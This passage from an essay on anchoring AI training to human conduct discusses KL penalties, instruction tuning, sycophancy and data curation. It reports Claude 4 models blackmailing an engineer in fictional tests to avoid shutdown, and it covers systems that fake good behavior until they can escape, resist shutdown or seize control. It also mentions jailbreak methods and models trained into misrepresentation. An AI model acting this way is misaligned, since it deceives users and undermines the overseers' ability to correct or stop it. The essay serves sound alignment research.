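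Defenders can point out that if an agent takes over work people already do and makes the same mistakes at the same rate, the expected number of mistakes doesn't change. A million sales conversations produce the same number of false deadlines whether one model or 10,000 salespeople conduct them. So scale alone is an objection only when the agent adds new activity, or when society would tolerate a fault less from a machine than from a person.

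But copies of a single model are also more likely to share faults than separate people are. Suppose an odd request persuades one clerk in 1,000 to reveal a customer's records. An attacker who calls one clerk will usually fail, and clerks who become suspicious can warn each other. If a model reveals the records with probability 0.001 in each conversation, the attacker can try 1,000 times and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a particular wording reliably triggers the fault, anyone who discovers that wording can use it on every copy. Developers can correct every copy at once, whereas an employer has to train clerks one at a time, but how much this helps depends on finding the fault before an attacker does.

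A failure rate that is acceptable for a person isn't automatically acceptable for an agent. Records of human conduct can provide at most the failure rate. Developers would also have to multiply that rate by the number of decisions the agent makes and the harm of each failure, and then consider how many failures could happen together.

### Familiar faults and strange ones

An agent that isn't anchored to human conduct may be more dangerous than one that is. People know human faults well and have built audits, contracts and courts to contain them. Many of these defenses will also apply to an agent that cheats as people do, but an agent with stranger habits might do damage that nobody thought to look for.

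Strange conduct can also be harmful without being malicious. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, a self-driving car at a four-way stop has to follow local custom even if it could invent a more efficient rule. In their tests, two Diplomacy programs trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders. A car that matched human behavior so rarely would cause trouble for other drivers.

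However, familiarity with human conduct does not reliably protect people from deception. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people correctly identified only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. They also misjudged Cicero's honesty, even though its moves were human-like. They suspected it of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for human senders, although the parser flagged fewer of its messages for broken promises. People had also become fairly good at telling which players were Cicero, so they may have distrusted it partly because it was a machine.

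I would expect familiar faults to be safer than unfamiliar ones in ordinary work, where existing safeguards apply.

 The advantage shrinks when the agent has powers that no person has had, because the safeguards were not designed for them either.

### Refusing certain acts matters more than resembling people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most extreme version of the worry that AI will be unlike people. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that current methods produce AI systems with a mix of alien drives that happen to earn high rewards in training. In their view, such a system would most want a world that people would consider worthless, and a superintelligent one could take over and create it.

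The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), accepts that the drives may well be alien but denies that disaster follows. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and speaks for himself. He mainly argues that developers need a system that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing control. Its goals don't have to be ones they would trust with unlimited power. Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning implies that even a system with perfect values might take over, since that would let it do more good, so having human-like goals would not stop it.

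Carlsmith uses "human-like" to describe motives built from concepts that people have, whether or not anyone acts on those motives. A machine that wanted only paperclips would count as human-like if it understood paperclips as people do. So his essay isn't directly about typical conduct, but it bears on what an anchor has to achieve.

The refusal Carlsmith has in mind applies to actions rather than outcomes. An honest person won't tell a lie now, even to avoid telling five later. Honesty rules out some options and other considerations decide among the rest, so the person isn't trying to minimize the number of lies in the world or find the most honest action available. Carlsmith compares this with recognizing cats in unusual photographs, which image classifiers do fairly well despite seeing differently from people. Producing the most cat-like image possible is a harder test, as Soares argued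 about faces.

Carlsmith illustrates the point with a system motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference makes the system harder to predict, but it causes a catastrophe only if the two concepts differ in a situation the system encounters, and in a way that leads it to seek power. Two honest people can also disagree about odd cases without either becoming dangerous. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster under extreme optimization, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong refusals.

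One objection is that a capable planner will search for ways around its refusals. Carlsmith accepts that this is a problem for any system that pursues long-term goals, as some useful systems must. The tilted distribution shows how limited the protection from a list of forbidden acts can be. If there are 100 equally likely routes to some disaster and developers remove 99 of them from the reference policy, an extra reward of $\beta \ln 100 \approx 4.6\beta$ for the last route restores the original odds of disaster. Asked about the danger of intense search at a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith agreed that it was a reason for concern, though he hoped that refusals would be less exposed to it than goals.

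A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that a system that cared only about reward would also behave well while developers could control it. Good behavior in new situations is therefore weak evidence about what it will do once it can escape. Carlsmith shares much of this worry. He treats a system that fakes good behavior as a separate problem that developers have to solve first, and he still calls relying on powerful systems with alien motives extremely dangerous. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether strangeness alone makes failure nearly certain, and on that narrower point he seems right.

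Carlsmith's view implies that developers should judge a reference policy mainly by how rarely it takes rogue options in the situations the agent will face. A policy that has odd habits but reliably refuses those options would be better than a typical one that sometimes goes rogue. Imitating typical human conduct may not produce some of these refusals. As Carlsmith notes in the talk, people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, the nearest human equivalents of shutdown and retraining, so a faithful imitator might resist too. If only one person in a million would accept such treatment, an agent that always accepted it would be 13.8 nats from the human prior, and the penalty for diverging from that prior would discourage the behavior that keeps the agent under control.

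Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that no current anchor would be enough for a superintelligent system. A network can predict what people do without sharing their motives, and they expect a superintelligent system to constantly face situations unlike its training, where a record of human conduct gives little guidance. They and Carlsmith agree that developers should aim for systems that accept correction before considering ones that don't need it. If that is the aim, the reference policy has to include conduct that few people have ever had reason to show.

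## What instruction tuning changes in the reference policy

Developers often compute the KL penalty against an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned from example answers and usually from human preferences as well. This reference policy can include conduct that hardly appears in the human record, such as accepting shutdown or retraining, which few people have ever had reason to do. It may also have lost some of the conduct found in that record.

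Suppose the earlier training was itself KL-anchored to the base model $\pi_0$, with reward $r_1$ and penalty weight $\beta_1$, and that it reached its optimum. If later training, with reward $r_2$ and weight $\beta_2$, measures its penalty from the result, the final optimum is

$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r_1(y)/\beta_1 \,+\, r_2(y)/\beta_2}.$$

The base model is still a factor in this product. In the sales example, suppose graders in the first stage scored candid advice $3\beta_1$ higher than the other replies but couldn't tell exaggeration from accuracy. Candid advice rises from 1% to 17% of replies, so a later policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the tuned reference, compared with 4.6 from the base model. Exaggeration is still half as common as the honest pitch because graders scored the two equally.

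But instruction tuning also trains the model to imitate example answers, which can shift probabilities in ways the formula doesn't cover, so researchers have to measure how closely a tuned model still resembles people.

### Predicting what people choose

The largest comparison so far looks at prediction. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, paired 120 base models with instruction-tuned versions from the same developers and tested how well each predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. (This is Eilam Shapira, not the Shapira who studied sycophancy in reward models.)

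In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale recommends products of varying quality, and the person decides 20 times whether to buy. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item, and either can leave to trade with someone else. The last group has two games, each played for ten rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

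For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game, followed by the start of a record with the decision left blank. They took the model's probabilities for the possible entries, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to sum to one. They correlated the probability of acceptance with people's actual decisions, and the model with the higher correlation in each pair won. They left out comparisons in which either model gave the valid entries less than 80% of its probability on average, or in which both correlations were below 0.3.

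| Setting | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in multi-round games. They still won about five to one when both models received the same plain text, and when both received the chat format that only the tuned model had been trained on. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers also told the models to predict what a human would do, and base models won 105 of 108 comparisons. So the tuned models didn't lose simply because they gave their own choice instead of predicting a person's.

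The result reverses when there is no history between the players. Tuned models won 4.1 to 1 on 2,416 one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between lotteries, which involve no opponent. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues argue that people follow textbook predictions fairly well in isolated decisions, but bluff, retaliate and return favors once they have a history with someone. On their account, tuning shifts a model's predictions toward norms, which makes them more accurate for isolated decisions and less accurate once there is a history. General damage from tuning would not explain this pattern, because it should have made the models worse everywhere.

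This fits the drift toward ideals that Sivaprasad and colleagues measured, which was stronger after instruction tuning in all five pairs of Llama models. But "norm" here covers both textbook rationality and conduct that people endorse. The paper's direct evidence for the shift comes from one-shot games, where tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. The average correlation with it was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual betrayal, while raters would presumably approve of cooperation. Tuned models predicted people better in that game too, in 57 of 71 pairs. The shift may therefore be as much toward textbook rationality as toward conduct that people endorse.

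Overconfidence in the instruction-tuned models could also explain some of the base models' advantage. Suppose people accept four equally common kinds of offer 5%, 45%, 55% and 95% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has a correlation of 0.64 with individual decisions. Rounding the probabilities to 0 and 1 lowers the correlation to 0.50, even though the model still predicts the more likely choice in every case. Such rounding would usually lower scores on the one-shot games too, so it can't be the whole explanation.

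The study never measures how models behave, so it doesn't show that tuned models behave better than base models. Whether a model predicts retaliation doesn't determine whether it retaliates when it plays. Some departures from the norm are also sensible, such as refusing to buy from a seller who lied last time, which most people would endorse.

The sample also has limits. The people all played against language models, though none knew this for certain. The 120 pairs come from only 23 model families, so the wins aren't independent, and all the models have public weights. Still, the advantage was large and appeared in every kind of repeated game. An instruction-tuned reference policy seems to be a poorer record of how people treat each other over time, which is the kind of conduct that matters most for a long-running agent.

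### Few tokens change, but they can decide the rest

Measured token by token, however, tuned models behave much like their base models. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the smallest Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the chat model's choice. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the tokens that tuning had shifted most set the tone of an answer, such as "However", "sorry" and "Remember", while most of the factual content came from tokens the base model already preferred. The two models' probabilities also grew more alike as an answer went on.

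Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that the changes were even more concentrated for harmful requests. They measured the KL divergence between tuned and base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each position of harmful answers, and it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They suggest that training examples hardly ever contain a harmful opening followed by a refusal, so training does little to change what comes after such an opening. An apparently well-behaved reference policy used for KL-anchoring may therefore have probabilities close to the base model's in contexts that instruction tuning rarely covered.

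Not all later training methods show this pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety before it answers. The trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout its responses to safety questions, but very low on general questions. The paper presents this as evidence of deeper change, though divergence doesn't show whether the new probabilities are better.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes even fewer tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained on problems with checkable answers. The comparison used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that can't exceed $\ln 2$. The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the version with tighter constraints on training, and at more than 83% for the other, which had no KL penalty. Supervised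 fine-tuning changed many more positions.

The same paper shows why these percentages are a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. In one experiment, the base model wrote solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but the next token came from the more tightly constrained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. Changing about 38 tokens per solution, or 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly that model's own score. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into that model's solutions lowered its accuracy to 8%. The replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable on their own, but they changed how the rest of the solution developed.

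The late emails work the same way. "Sorry, only just saw this" and "Sorry, I kept putting this off" begin with the same word, and the next word determines whether the message is an excuse or an admission. A model tuned to produce the admission might assign very different probabilities from its base model at that position and the same probabilities everywhere else. A change that is small by token count would then replace a lie with the truth.

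The usual method also understates the difference, because the base model always continues text that the tuned model began. After "Sorry, I kept", both models will predict similar words, even if the base model would rarely have started that way. Even a small average difference adds up over a long answer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 400-token answer is 20 nats from the base model, which was the entire budget of the teacher that learned to stay silent.

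Tuning changes some of the base model's choices more than others. *Nudging* (2024) found that three tuned models disagreed with their base models more often where the base model was uncertain. In *Sparse but Critical*, even at the positions that changed most, the trained models' new first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. But this depends on the method, as the training recipe in *Rebellious Student* (2026) made tokens with a base probability below one in a thousand the first choice over ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

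Instruction tuning mostly selects among things the base model was already fairly likely to write. Where the base model was about equally likely to write an excuse or an admission, a little tuning can make the admission more likely. But when a kind of conduct almost never appears in human text, most of these methods would seldom make it the most likely response.

### What raters approve of in the moment

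If tuning selects among the base model's options, the result depends on what the raters reward. Raters often reward what pleases them at the time, though they might instead reward what people endorse on reflection.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that all five assistants they tested were sycophantic, for example by giving in when a user challenged a correct answer. In the human comparisons they analyzed, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Some base models are sycophantic before any fine-tuning, so raters aren't the only cause, but their preferences can preserve the sycophancy or make it worse.

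More recent evidence supports this, including the tests of reward models in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site that collects people's votes between chatbots' answers, lists sycophancy among the known biases of such votes. It also notes that the beginning of an answer influences raters disproportionately, which may partly explain why tuning changes the first tokens most.

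In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's changes together had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Cheng and colleagues, who found that assistants flatter more than people do, also tested how this flattery affects users. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training on those ratings would move the reference policy away from typical human conduct, since people flatter less. It would probably also move the policy away from what the same participants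 would endorse after thinking it over, because few people would say they want advice that makes them less willing to repair a relationship.

Raters also like familiar phrasing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and relate it to findings in psychology that people prefer text that is easy to process. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers, choosing pairs in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They model the reward as

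$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y),$$

where $u(y)$ is how useful the answer really is and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,[u(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)]/\beta} = \pi_0(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, e^{\,u(y)/\beta}.$$

The exponent on the prior is now greater than one, so training sharpens the prior, as a low temperature does.

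This changes the earlier conclusion that the false excuse stays nine times as common as the admission at every value of $\beta$ when both earn the same reward. Suppose raters find the two equally useful but slightly prefer familiar phrasing, with $\alpha = 0.1$. The excuse becomes 14 times as common at $\beta = 0.5$, 81 times at $\beta = 0.1$ and 729 times at $\beta = 0.05$. A weaker penalty makes the typical answer more dominant because that answer now earns a higher reward.

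If raters prefer what is familiar, good behavior that is rare also becomes less likely. To become as likely as the honest pitch, candid advice has to be more useful by $(\alpha + \beta) \ln 60$, whereas $\beta \ln 60$ would be enough without that preference. Even if developers reduce the KL penalty $\beta$ almost to zero, candid advice will still need an advantage of about $4.1\alpha$.

The size of this effect in real training is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their estimates can't be used in it directly. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Clear writing is often easier to predict than muddled writing, and raters who prefer it aren't showing a bias.

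Developers increasingly use models as raters, and there the evidence is more reassuring. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through each stage of training, both as writers and as judges of short stories. The tuned versions wrote more predictable stories, which were 7–9% less surprising per token in one family and 24–25% less in the other, as measured using an unrelated base model. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, tuning increased their preference for the more predictable one by an estimated less than one percentage point in every case. The study used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points on the most different pairs.

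The tuned judges had other problems. Their choices depended more on length and on the order of the stories, and when asked which story was more creative, one of them chose a version with the words scrambled over the original 87% of the time. Replacing people with small models may avoid the preference for familiar text, but it doesn't bring the ratings any closer to considered judgment.

### One answer where people would give many

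Nik Khah and Bahreini measured predictability with the unrelated model and found that nearly all the increase came from training models to imitate example answers, before any preference training. So raters' taste can't be the only reason tuned models produce less varied output.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the loss by the branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's actual probabilities. Tuning reduced it by a factor of two to five overall in Llama models, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of answers. Giving a base model a short opening in an assistant's style also reduced it sharply. They therefore suggest that tuning mostly steers the model toward predictable kinds of text it had already learned to produce, which agrees with the token measurements.

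*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* shows how extreme the narrowing can be. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls asking for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When asked to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A all 200 times. Yet when asked to give the whole distribution in one reply, it was almost exactly right. The average error was 0.03 for describing distributions and 0.52 for sampling from them, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompts stated the distribution, so a description could just repeat it.

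A test with opinion polls is more informative because the model had to supply the distribution itself. GPT-4o answered 100 survey questions in the role of various Americans, and its pooled answers had an error of 0.46 when compared with those of real respondents. The error fell to 0.22 when the model was instead asked how the population would answer.

Base models have the sampling problem, and instruction tuning makes it worse. In the three model families tested, the average error rose from about 0.2 in the base models to 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 in the tuned ones. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of tuning, the error rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Further training on ordinary code, without instructions, did not have this effect on a Qwen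 model.

A tuned model may therefore still encode how people behave, even though its own answers no longer vary as people's do. This also qualifies the result about games, because Shapira and colleagues read their predictions from the probabilities of single words, where tuned models are overconfident. Asking the tuned models to state what percentage of people would accept an offer might have produced better predictions.

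Losing variety in a reference policy is harmless if the remaining answer is the best one. But if it is only the most common acceptable answer, better ones become harder to reach. Suppose tuning made the honest pitch nearly universal but cut candid advice from 1% to 0.01% of replies. The assistant would no longer manipulate customers, but the KL divergence from the reference needed to make it always candid would rise from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, and later training would rarely sample a candid reply to reward.

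Developers can restore variety without any training. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing by asking for several answers with their probabilities. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, instead used further training on human data. They divide the chance that two independent model answers to the same question match by the corresponding chance for human answers. For the original sales records, the human chance is $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.01^2 \approx 0.46$, so an assistant that always made the honest pitch would have a ratio of about 2.2.

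Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models. Three began with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on social surveys, but after enough training on people's survey answers, all four had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, some of the models were more varied than people at first, and training moved them toward the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two chances of a match is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that imitates people closely enough must be about as varied as they are.

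Such training would also bring back human faults. An assistant that copied the sales records perfectly would have a ratio of 1 and would manipulate 9% of hesitant customers. But replies could be just as varied with less manipulation. If 9% of replies were candid and 1% manipulative, instead of the reverse, the chance of a match would be the same.

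## Choosing better examples to imitate

Training on records of human behavior restores people's faults along with their variety, but developers can choose which records the model learns from. Suppose the sales company discards most of its old conversations and adds many from its most scrupulous staff. In the new prior (the numbers are again invented), 75% of replies to hesitant customers are honest pitches, 20% are candid advice, 4% exaggerate and 1% manipulate. The same KL penalty now keeps the model close to a better prior.

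| | Original prior | Curated prior |
|---|---|---|
| KL cost of always giving candid advice | 4.6 nats | 1.6 nats |
| KL cost of never exaggerating or manipulating | 0.49 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Reward advantage candid advice needs to match the honest pitch | $4.1\beta$ | $1.3\beta$ |
| Reward advantage exaggeration needs to match it | $0.7\beta$ | $2.9\beta$ |

At the optimum, replacing the prior $\pi_0$ with a curated prior $\pi_0'$ has the same effect as keeping $\pi_0$ and adding $\beta \ln[\pi_0'(y)/\pi_0(y)]$ to the reward. Curation in effect adds about $3\beta$ to the reward for candid advice and subtracts about $2\beta$ from the reward for exaggeration. It does this even where graders can't tell exaggeration from accuracy, so when they reward both equally, exaggeration is about one-nineteenth as common as honesty instead of half as common.

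Deleting bad examples would not have been enough, because making a rare good behavior more common requires adding examples of it. If the company had removed every exaggerated or manipulative reply and added nothing, the honest pitch would make up 98.4% of the remaining records and candid advice 1.6%. Always giving candid advice would still incur a penalty of 4.1 nats.

### Filtering and labeling text

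Developers can curate examples as early as pretraining, when the model first learns to predict text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to do this on very small models, with 124 million parameters. Automatic scorers checked for offensive language, personal information, and code that broke Python's style guide. One method deleted low-scoring documents. Another, conditional training, kept everything but put a marker before each sentence or line of code showing whether it had scored well or badly. To use the finished model, the program supplies the "good" marker and the model continues from there.

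Markers reduced the average offensiveness score of the model's text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well and gave the best code style, but on the personal information and code tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method. One measure of ability was the KL divergence from GPT-3, which, according to the paper, favors models trained as GPT-3 was. The model trained with markers roughly matched an ordinary one on language tests but not at writing working code.

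Starting early helped, since the model produced about 40% more personal information when the markers appeared only in the second half of training than when they appeared throughout. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The paper therefore offers no good comparison with KL-anchoring.

Markers also suit an assistant that has to describe people as well as help them. In principle, a model trained with markers can use all its training text to predict how a landlord will react to a complaint, but write the complaint using only the "good" mode. A model trained on filtered text has less to base the prediction on.

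Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered, labeled and rewrote training data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of 10,000 texts, and a classifier trained on those ratings helped sort 600 billion tokens. Another model then rewrote harmful pages to explain what was wrong with them. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst pages also supplied material for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and for articles on ethics. Together with a decoding method that steers away from text the model would tag as harmful, these changes cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard tests stayed about the same, but the model refused some harmless requests.

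*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) shows two attacks that still work. One adds a string of characters found by automated search, and the other supplies the opening of a compliant answer. These cases show that a model can write harmful text even after its developers have cleaned or rewritten its training data, though they don't show how often such attacks succeed.

Image generators have the same problem. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a generator trained only on images that four automatic judges all considered safe still made unsafe images 13.8% of the time on the test prompts. Presumably it combined harmless things it had learned into something harmful. Filtering had a negligible effect on image quality. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on a set of attractive images that all four judges also considered safe, every model made unsafe images more often.

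Commercial filtering can be much narrower than the filtering in these experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining. The developers addressed the model's principles later. They trained a separate copy on data about how the model should behave, then taught the final model from both that copy and a more capable one.

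### Why some bad text may help

Removing every example of a fault can make the fault harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and the prompts are about minority groups.

| Later correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
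|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. Weak steering did little damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text, but strong steering did considerable damage, especially to the model trained on 4chan data. Adding toxic text to the training data helped up to a point, but steering worked less well when toxic text exceeded 10% of the data.

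The proposed explanation concerns how networks store concepts. A network represents each concept as a direction, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of concept $i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. In a toy network, a concept that rarely appeared in the data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as its data increased. A model that has read enough abuse may therefore represent toxicity more distinctly, so that developers can suppress it without disturbing much else.

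The KL formula misses this effect. If we treat the scores as rough shares, eliminating toxicity would require moving 0.53 nats from the clean model and 0.68 from the mixed one, which suggests that the mixed model should be slightly harder to correct. But the formula includes only probabilities, and training also depends on how well the network separates the fault from everything around it. Exaggeration may be harder to separate than toxicity, because abuse often shows in the wording, while an exaggerated claim about a vacuum cleaner looks just like an accurate one.

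### Stories about well-behaved machines

There are hardly any human records of some kinds of conduct, such as accepting shutdown, so developers have to write the examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects what a model does when told it is an AI assistant. It compared four 6.9-billion-parameter base models that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text, which includes science fiction about murderous computers and research on deceptive ones. The second was trained after a blocklist had removed about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

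The models then faced scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue a similar goal at people's expense. The table shows how often they chose that action. The synthetic documents covered the first group of scenarios but not the second.

| What the model read about AI | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
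| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, as in the sales arithmetic. Tice and colleagues suggest this is also because their good documents often show an AI considering the harmful option and deciding against it, while the filtered model was trained on almost no examples of an AI in that situation.

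Most of the gain remained after later training as an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. The good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points. Developers may not need to add the good examples early. When they came only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model chose the bad action 15% of the time after later training, compared with 13% when they appeared throughout.

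The models probably had not just memorized answers, because some scenarios had no matching documents. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both groups of questions, and choosing between two written options is a weak test of conduct, for the same reasons as in Shen and colleagues' study. The researchers trained each version only once. They found that good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

One result resembles the 4chan finding. After further training, the model trained on extra examples of bad AI conduct behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, though not as well as the one trained on good examples.

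### Demonstrations and the reasons behind them

Anthropic has used similar methods on its commercial models. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mostly to a gap in the models' safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat. When a model had to act as an agent with tools, it fell back on its pretraining prior and continued the scenario like a dramatic story. The models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation.

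Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did nothing wrong, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts the assistant still did nothing wrong but more often explained why, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. The persona selection model suggests a reason. An assistant that ignores an opportunity for blackmail might be principled or might not have noticed it, whereas one that explains its refusal is more clearly principled.

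The most efficient examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, were the ones least like the test. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate to about 1%, while transcripts resembling the test took 85 million tokens to do the same. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's stated principles.

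In January 2026, Anthropic published the current version of those principles as *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, a long description of the character and conduct it wants Claude to have. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to write synthetic training data and to rank possible answers. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behavior.

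A company obtained these results on its own models, largely with its own tests. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports a test in which researchers split the constitution into 205 rules. Newer Claude models broke these rules much less often than older ones, though they still sometimes used fabricated data. Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the constitution may not account for all of the improvement.

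### A good prior with a bad reward

A curated prior gives limited protection when a fault is rewarded. If exaggerated replies receive $2\beta$ more reward than other replies, they make up 24% of the curated assistant's replies at the optimum and 76% of the original assistant's. With an advantage of $5\beta$, they make up 86% of the curated assistant's replies. At the common setting of $\beta = 0.001$, an advantage of $2.9\beta$ is about 0.003 units of reward. Graders who consistently preferred exaggeration by 0.01 units would make it nearly universal, whichever prior the company started from.

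El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models that rarely show a fault are optimized for an audience's approval. They used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama with 8 billion parameters. For each of 1,024 electronics products, the model wrote two sales pitches, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with campaign statements and with social media posts about the news. They instructed the models to stay truthful and trained them without a KL penalty.

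The table gives the share of messages with each fault before and after the second kind of training, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
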